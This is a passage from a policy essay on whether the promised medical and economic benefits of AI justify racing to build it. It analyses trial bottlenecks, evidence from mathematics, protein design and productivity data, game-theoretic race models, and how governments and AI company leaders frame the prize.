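as long as d is no more than D. With D = 2 and s = 2, a one-year delay costs six months. No delay, however long, can cost more than a year, because after two years the researchers have found the cure without the model.

Suppose a disease would take researchers 50 years to cure without the model, and the model gives them Amodei's tenfold speed-up. Delaying the model by one year would then delay the cure by almost 11 months, and delaying it by ten years would delay the cure by nine years. The eight years of trials follow in either case, so they don't change these differences. The case for speed is thus much stronger for diseases that nobody is close to curing than for those that are nearly cured, but the hard diseases are also the ones the model is least certain to help with.

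If trials are short of patients, staff or money, finding another candidate sooner only lengthens the queue for testing. Osteoporosis is already close to this point, since researchers can pick good candidates but few investors will pay to test them. Delays also discourage investment in other diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by between 7 and 23 per cent. Shorter trials can therefore lead to more discovery as well as quicker approval.

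Gains for individual scientists can overstate the gain for science. Hao, Xu and colleagues found that researchers who use AI have more impact while science as a whole narrows its focus (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024). One reason may be that AI works best where data are already plentiful. MIT has said it has no confidence in the data or the research in a 2024 study that had seemed to offer stronger evidence of faster discovery, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). In that study, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials found in a company laboratory.

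### Quick results in mathematics and biology

Mathematics has almost none of these bottlenecks. A proof needs no cells or patients, and a computer can check it. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a silver medal. A year later general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. In this field a stronger general model can bring better results within a year, though it would take further steps to get from a proof to a cure or higher pay.

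The evidence from biology is more mixed. Anthropic set up a research group in spring 2026 to see whether general models could speed up discoveries like CRISPR, and reported the group's first find that September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026). About 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for about 21 hours. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes did, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) noted that the technical report did not show that the key enzyme was active.

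It is also unclear how much time Claude saved. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. If the team's work had no influence, Claude found in a day something that specialists had taken much longer to recognise. But in the history of CRISPR, noticing the odd repeats was quick, and working out what to do with them took 25 years. Amodei would say that AI can shorten that stage too, but this has not yet been tested with Claude's find.

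Protein design is closer to medicine. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that two of its general models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. This work has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with a usual 10 to 15 per cent. Adaptyv, the company whose automated laboratory tested the proteins, called the performance expert-level. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, but binding can be measured objectively, and Adaptyv has released the sequences and data for others to check. The result is evidence that AI can save a lot of time at the start of drug discovery, though a protein that binds to its target still has to be developed into a drug and go through trials.

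### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), a technology with many uses usually becomes better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only later do measurable productivity gains appear. Factory owners, for example, took decades to rearrange their plants around electric motors.

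So far most of the visible growth comes from building AI. According to Fortune (2025), the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. He thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what the boom added.

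A slowdown in frontier development could quickly reduce spending on data centre construction, and builders and shareholders would lose income, as they might when any building boom ends. But the growth that Amodei hopes for would have to come from what people do with AI once the data centres are built.

Economists disagree about whether that growth has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the optimistic view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". In this view, productivity follows a J-shaped curve because firms spend time and money reorganising before the new technology makes them more productive. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more sceptical view. Output per hour grew by roughly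 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but a measure that adjusts for extra equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines grew by only 0.07 per cent.

The 0.07 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with a large gain from AI so far, though one year of data is noisy, and a J-curve would start with weak figures anyway. How well firms use the models they already have probably matters more for growth in the next year or two than whether a better one appears.

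### Getting the benefits from narrower systems

If so much of the wait comes after discovery, people might get most of the benefits without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, took roughly this position in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. They also said that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and the statement treats these benefits as compatible with the ban.

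Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the institute, had made the case at greater length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and encourage "tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. An example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is superhuman at one task and does nothing on its own. To enforce the prohibition, he proposes legal caps on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

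Aguirre's proposal would restrict more than the statement would. A ban on superintelligence would still allow general models that fall short of it, including those that designed the proteins. Aguirre's proposal is more likely to restrict a project like the enzyme search, in which hundreds of copies of a general model worked for most of a day without human help.

Medicine gives the proposal some support. AlphaFold won its creators a Nobel Prize, and the drug rentosertib came from purpose-built software. Wider use of existing models could also help a great deal. Pierson argued this about cancer research, and Amodei's own estimate that AI in use delivers only a small part of its potential implies it too. Health care in poor countries depends heavily on delivery. Amodei expected that even with powerful AI, only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10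 years.

The usual reply is that general capability drives the discoveries. Amodei says he means a "virtual biologist" that would plan experiments, invent methods and direct people in the laboratory, and he regards AlphaFold as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Fengli Xu, one of the researchers who found that AI narrows science, made a similar point to Sciencenews.dk in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. He said that when he asks scientists at his lectures whether AlphaFold would help their projects, few raise a hand, but perhaps 80 to 90 per cent do when he offers them a junior PhD student. A show of hands is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect this result, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out, and most research problems have no such collection.

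More intelligence may bring diminishing returns. The economics newsletter Noahpinion quotes an argument that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, where improvements hardly matter beyond some point. Anthropic itself has written, in an article on AI agents in biology, that reasoning is not the only bottleneck, because agents often lack a reliable way to query biological databases. Ordinary software could fix that for existing models.

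Narrow systems suit problems with a clear target and plenty of data, such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a molecule to block a known protein. The case for general models is stronger in mathematics, in searches through large and messy records, and in research that involves many kinds of task. General models may also be the best hope for progress on Alzheimer's disease and ageing, where scientists do not yet know what to target, but this is still mostly a forecast.

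The successes of general models are evidence against restricting AI to narrow tools. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because they came from models well short of it. Someone could accept that general capability drives discovery and still sign the institute's statement. To estimate what patients would lose by waiting, researchers would need to give successive models the same biological problems and follow the results into the clinic, which would take years.

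## How a promised prize becomes a reason to race

If researchers in Shanghai found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients in Chicago would benefit too. Someone who wants the cure only for the patients' sake has no reason to care which country finds it. Military power is different, because one country's gain is largely its rivals' loss. Whether AI's promise pushes countries and companies to race therefore depends on how much of the prize only the winner would get.

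### How rivalry makes the leader less safe

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this pressure mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

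A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is enmity, the share of a safe outcome's value that a team loses if a rival wins. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI turns out safe, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

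s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with public information.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams' abilities stay the same but enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.2 it can be completely safe. Even a leader that would much rather be careful takes risks, because it knows how much risk its rival would accept to win.

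More competitors make this worse, because the second-best team is likely to be closer behind. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Racing also lowers the teams' own average payoff. Under the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that restates the model, two teams at an enmity of 1 each get a sixth of the prize on average, compared with half under a binding agreement to be completely safe.

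### Exclusive and shared prizes

Armstrong and colleagues take enmity as given, but a simple illustration that goes beyond their paper shows how a promised prize can produce it. Suppose a safe AI is worth v to each side whoever builds it, and a further B to the winner alone. The loser keeps v out of the v + B that it could have had, so 1 − e = v/(v + B), and

e = B/(v + B)

For a leader that is 0.2 ahead, some invented values give these results:

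| Value to each side (v) | Extra value to the winner (B) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 240 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

The technology is more valuable in both of the other rows than in the top row. A larger exclusive prize halves the leader's safety, while a larger shared prize lets the leader be completely safe. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains would also favor safety, because it would move value from the exclusive prize, B, to the shared prize, v.

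The teams respond to the prize they expect. If a president convinces a rival government that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, that government's enmity rises even if the prospect is imaginary. Talk of cures that everyone would share should reduce enmity, as long as foreign listeners believe they would get them.

### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity, know capabilities either exactly or not at all, and settle on their final choices at once instead of reacting to each other over time. The race also has a clear finish line, and nobody earns money before reaching it. No team can pause and resume, and one team's safety research never helps another.

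*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a model in which two firms choose their speed at every moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β.

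Two equally capable firms that start level with safety both earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing forever when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing. The right-hand side is the profit growth that they give up by slowing down. For example, if profits would grow by 10 per cent a year with both firms at top speed, and safety advances half as fast, pacing pays once the risk reaches 5 per cent a year.

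Firms don't always do what would profit them both. When the risk is low, they race, even without enmity or talk of China. When the risk is high enough, racing isn't worthwhile for either firm, even though the model includes only their own lost profits and not anyone else's losses. In between, each firm races if it expects the other to race and otherwise paces itself. Language could matter most in this middle range, because a public promise to go as fast as possible may settle what the other firm expects. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's result, since they do not model speeches.

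The two models give opposite results on secrecy. In the older one, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent when neither team knows anyone's capabilities, because a leader that cannot see a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Their result seems more relevant to a slowdown agreement, which the firms would have to maintain over time. It supports oversight that shows each company what the others have built internally, as well as what they have released.

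### How governments describe the prize

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It adds that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

The three officials who signed the introduction also promised new drugs and materials, better sources of energy, mathematical breakthroughs and the reading of ancient scrolls. Most of these benefits would spread across borders, since a drug works wherever doctors can prescribe it and a proof is available to anyone who reads it. Military superiority and the power to set standards belong mainly to the winner. But the officials called the whole opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and wrote that winning the race would bring a golden age of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness,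 and national security", which makes the shared benefits sound as exclusive as the military ones.

In the illustration above, this wording moves value from v to B. A reader who thinks the loser would still get 60 per cent of AI's value has an enmity of 0.4. If the plan persuades this reader that everything depends on winning, enmity rises to 1, and the safety of a leader 0.2 ahead falls from 0.5 to 0.2. President Trump's later slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", goes further by leaving nothing for the loser. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it as evidence of how widely the race story is accepted in Washington.

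The plan's introduction argues for speed, but its detailed proposals are more mixed. It calls for removing regulations and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It also identifies slow adoption, more than a shortage of models, as the main obstacle to getting full value from AI, which weakens the case for hurrying the next model. And it proposes government testing of frontier models for national security risks and research into how AI systems reach their outputs, which would give the state some capacity for oversight.

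The White House's web page for the *AI Action Plan* promises "economic and security benefits", while the plan itself says "military" instead of "security". The softer word might reassure American voters, but the sentence before it on the page still uses "dominance". Business leaders liked the combination of prize and race. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's collection of comments on the plan, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised both the mission to win and the attention to AI's benefits. Companies that build or sell AI had good commercial reasons to welcome a plan that promised fewer rules and faster permits.

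China's State Council also used competitive language in 2017, when it set out to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI (in the translation quoted by the software vendor SymphonyAI) and make the country a world leader by 2030. More recent documents describe a different prize. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that China's AI+ Initiative concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore paths for developing it.

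If China mainly wants AI for growth at home, it can get much of what it wants without winning the race. But its public statements may not reveal all its aims, because governments write them partly for foreign readers and a secret military programme would not appear in an industrial plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though Transformer notes that their companies invest far less in it than American companies do. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

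### The dangers of race language

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They accepted that the race language partly reflected reality, since companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

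The story can affect politics even if nobody speeds up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use it to make domestic rules look like a handicap and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Republican senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing on AI, said America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A legislator who accepts this argument can reject a safety rule without disputing that it would make AI safer.

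In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Grace Werner (2024) described how the leading AI companies went, within about two years, from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of what would happen if China took the lead. Werner thinks that some executives sincerely believe the warning, but that it also helps companies win government support and avoid unwanted regulation.

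Werner worries most that the message will also reach Beijing. If Chinese leaders believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they have reason to catch up by any means, including theft, or to stop American progress by disrupting the supply of chips. Americans then see the threat they were warned about and speed up. She thinks companies might reasonably raise the alarm only if Beijing were fully committed to a race and Washington were lagging, which she did not think was true in 2024.

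In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race metaphor is wrong. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but AI has no such finish line, so a leader could make its victory last only by conquering or disabling its rival. They also argue that faster American development speeds up China's, because knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods largely secret, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later.

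They also think lasting commercial dominance is unlikely, because customers can easily switch to another model. They admit that this part of their argument is less certain and that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because so much of its progress consists of ideas and software, but the chips used to train AI depend on those same printing machines.

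### Whether race language makes anyone go faster

AI companies would compete hard even if nobody mentioned China. They want customers, investors and scarce researchers, and their closest rivals are mostly American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of the debate, quotes the argument that the actual race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". Arbel and Tokson expect normal competition to continue without talk of a race, which leaves the question of how much that talk adds to the competition.

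People respond to a rival's behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference.

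Their more interesting results come from unplanned analyses of 338 people. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players risked only their own winnings. The experiment supports the idea that one side's hasty moves make the other side hastier, but it cannot show that a speech about haste has the same effect, because the researchers did not vary how anyone described the race.

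The history of American policy suggests that officials often use the race story to justify decisions they made for other reasons. According to Transformer, the Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while officials under Trump used it to argue for selling American chips and software as widely as possible. Since the same story was used to support opposite chip policies, it cannot by itself explain either one.

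Timing raises a similar doubt. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released its rival to o1. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, then said DeepSeek's success showed the decision was right. That success may have helped to defend the decision, but it cannot have caused it, because campaign aides would have prepared the revocation well beforehand.

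Defence policy offers stronger evidence of an effect. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to bring AI into a range of its systems because "speed wins" in a race. According to Arbel and Tokson, he said the military must accept that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably pursue human goals. He gave the race as his reason for accepting less safety. But the order concerns the use of AI and does not show that any company trained a more capable model sooner.

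Evidence about Beijing's response is thinner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the American plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand by a publication whose main funder works on catastrophic risks. It is still useful because it describes the effect that critics of race language predict, in this case damage to support for oversight.

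Listeners can also doubt claims about a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. The New Yorker later reported that one official came to see the claim as a sales pitch.

Other false alarms besides Kennedy's missile gap have had real consequences. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, note that mistaken fears about other countries' technology have led the United States to rush into weapons it did not necessarily need. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes claims like Kennedy's recurring over the following decades. In those cases the government decided how many weapons to buy, but private companies set the pace of most frontier development, so a government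 that fears a rival's progress has to influence them through contracts, permits, subsidies or the removal of rules.

To show that language adds to racing, researchers would need to find a change in behaviour that revenue and rivals' products cannot explain. They could compare companies that depend heavily on defence contracts with companies that don't, before and after a shift in official language. Stronger evidence would be internal records showing that managers shortened safety tests because of China when no domestic competitor was about to release a model. The Chinese equivalent would be budget papers that cite American speeches as the reason for new spending on AGI. Experiments can test how people respond to different wording, but the results may not apply to the people who run AI laboratories, since they are not the participants.

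There is fairly good evidence so far that race language helps politicians resist regulation, because they publicly cite the race as their reason. There is little direct evidence that such language makes companies train models faster. It could still matter a great deal if the companies are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and pacing can last, but nobody has measured the risk well enough to know whether they are.

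### The case that the race is real

Someone who thinks the race is real can accept that politicians exaggerate it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the country that paused falls to −2, whatever either government has said about racing. This result follows from the definition, which leaves out the danger from AI itself but fairly describes how a defence ministry might see the problem.

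Countries may race even when they take the shared danger into account. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they race whenever leading is better than following, even if both are bad. Suppose the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 30. Each would rather that nobody raced, but neither wants to be the follower. A voluntary pause does not change these numbers, so the paper predicts that such agreements will fail. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model can watch each other and respond. Which view a government accepts should depend on how well it could detect cheating.

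The worry about China is reasonable even if China isn't racing today. Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, so a long pause in the United States alone could erase the American lead before anyone knew Beijing's intentions. If AI systems become good enough to improve themselves, a lead of a few months might grow into a lasting one. Amodei, who now calls for pacing AI development, has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He has proposed that allied democracies advance quickly while denying rivals the most important chips.

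Some doubt that a lead would be so decisive. In an article for the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang argued that Chinese laboratories would probably follow soon after an American superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be America. Racing could also bring war, partly because neither side can count AI systems the way it can count missiles. If humans lose control of the technology, the country that built it first loses too.

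The case that the race is real is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one side, but it gives much less support to going as fast as possible, especially if each advance soon leaks to the rival. A leader can also protect its lead by guarding its models from theft or limiting the rival's access to chips. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

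In the race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (s = Δ/e). A bigger lead therefore makes the leader safer, but measures that slow a rival can also increase enmity. If chip controls double the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.25. Werner describes some reaction of this kind. China answered American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking, and by expanding its own chip industry, including through a new $47.5 billion fund in May 2024. China was responding to a policy that cut it off from chips, which is a much stronger signal than a speech.

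## How AI companies write about benefits

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay on the benefits they expected from AI. Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, on his personal website on 23 September. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten thousand words long, followed in October. Both essays were written for readers with no technical background, and neither announced a product. The two companies have since repeated many of the same promises, but what they ask for in return has changed a good deal.

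### Why Amodei had said so little about benefits

Amodei began by explaining that he and Anthropic had talked mostly about risks because he thought work on them did more good. He expected market forces to bring the technology and many of its benefits regardless, while people could still change how likely the dangers were. He also worried that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He added that spending too much time "talking your book", a traders' phrase for praising what one already owns, was bad for the soul. He disliked AI leaders who spoke like prophets of salvation, and he thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay anyway because he believed people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them.

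In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of the two essays, Barkett (2026) calls this opening a "self-exemption move". Amodei criticises grandiose prophecy and then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. In Barkett's view, the disclaimer makes the predictions more believable but no more modest. That is only partly fair, because Amodei's list of bottlenecks does restrain his forecast. Without those bottlenecks, he would have had little reason to doubt that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in a year.

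Amodei's point about market forces matters more for policy. If most of the benefits will come anyway, a company cannot justify building frontier models by saying that patients are waiting. It has to argue that its involvement will make the technology safer or fairer, and it has less reason to argue for faster development. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers more open about safety, as Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

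### From shared prosperity to power lines

Altman had fewer reservations. He promised that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", and described history as a path from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age. He conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but called the upside "so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves" and to the future to work out how to handle the risks. This makes managing the technology well a duty and leaves out the option of not building it. Barkett finds a similar duty in both essays, which present continued suffering among the world's poorest and sickest people as the result of not going ahead, so that critics have to justify themselves. This is the argument that people will die if AI is delayed, made without estimating how many people or how long a delay.

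Altman argued for more computing power in an essay quoted in Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. He warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Two months later, OpenAI (2024) published infrastructure proposals for the United States that cited the essay and a newspaper article by Altman on democratic and authoritarian AI. The company asked for a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to pay for power lines, fibre-optic cable and gas pipelines.

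Altman's reason for all this building was that more people should be able to use AI cheaply. Data centres do serve that purpose, but a company can also use them to train a stronger model. A legislator who votes for the power lines so that everyone can have AI is therefore also supporting frontier development, even if nobody has argued for it.

### Where the risks come in

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded writing by AI executives and investors sentence by sentence. Their most common response to a worry about AI was to acknowledge it, often just before proposing more technology.

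In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. He cautioned that there would be new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open source, meaning free for anyone to download and adapt. But he added that a free society should still empower people as much as possible. He asked nothing of governments, but he did mention that Meta had the resources to build massive infrastructure. That would have interested investors, since the letter came out hours before Meta's quarterly results call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*.

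Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the line about open source as a hint that Meta might retreat from its policy of open release. Meta evidently did, because in August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Keeping a model closed may be safer, but it also stops competitors from using it for free, so this caution need not have hurt Meta's business. Meta did not slow its spending. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported capital expenditure of $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier.

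In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman proposed dealing with the risks by first solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He asked the world to start discussing what limits to set but did not ask for any law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

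A year later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) how the company hoped to solve alignment. Their first goal was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI systems might do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They expected to need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. This makes safety one of the benefits of frontier development and gives people worried about safety a reason to want more capable models. Altman and Pachocki may be right that alignment work needs these systems, and Bostrom's case for a late pause rests on a similar expectation. But they also expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If so, the systems that speed up safety work would also shorten the time available for it.

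OpenAI has sometimes mentioned risks after benefits, which gives the risks more weight. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that although the potential upsides are "enormous", it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. It added that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI comes closer to improving itself. A company's requests are better evidence of what it wants than the order of its clauses.

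### Benefits joined to national advantage

Industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 appealed to both innovation and national rivalry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the themes in those hearings, quotes Christina Montgomery of IBM, who asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, to reduce risks "without hindering innovation". Senators also heard a warning against adopting rules like China's. Several senators linked unrestricted development to American values after industry witnesses had done so. This is consistent with companies having supplied the argument, but the senators may well have believed it already.

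Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has written in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Google's statement that "democracies should lead" in a "global competition", and reports that the company quietly dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. The pledge had ruled out some military work, so dropping it gave Google possible new customers as well as a patriotic purpose. There is less writing by Nvidia's leaders to examine. Pérez-Urbina included Jensen Huang and the company's technology chief among 19 powerful executives and investors, but the study's final selection contains nothing by either. Huang made his promises of prosperity and American success that September in interviews and on stage.

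Amodei used the value of AI differently in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI risk. He argued that if democracies stopped building AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, because its economic and military value was too great for anyone to talk them out of it. Quartz summed up his view as a prize so "glittering" that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow down, and observed that he was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

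Altman had offered the prize as a reason to want AI, while Amodei used it to explain why nobody would stop developing it. Amodei's argument could encourage speed just as much, because a company that might have slowed down if others did has less reason to hold back once the head of a leading laboratory has called a slowdown untenable. Amodei regretted that opportunity, not risk, was by then driving many political decisions. He asked only for limited rules while evidence of danger accumulated, though eight months later he was calling for AI development to be paced.

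In between, Amodei asked for considerably more in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Addressing mainly American policymakers, he proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. But he feared that regulation would hold back drugs and other products that AI helps to create. Drug candidates typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he thought a surge of new ones would overwhelm it. He therefore wanted regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

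This separates two kinds of speed that *The Intelligence Age* did not distinguish. Someone can accept Amodei's hopes for medicine, support faster drug approval, and still want closer checks on frontier models. The promised cures are a more convincing argument for faster approval than for speed in general, because so much of the wait for a new drug comes after its discovery.

His passage on geopolitics supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote that a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind could be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips and AI's benefits among its members and deny the chips to adversaries, while trying to draw in the rest of the world. Sharing should lower enmity among countries that expect to join, but for a government that expects to be left out, the passage is a warning that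 it will be militarily outmatched.

Amodei rejected the popular industry view that AI needed "better marketing". He wrote that people were worried because they saw that the risks were real. Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a draft law on testing and promised substantial money to promote it.

### Who should decide the pace

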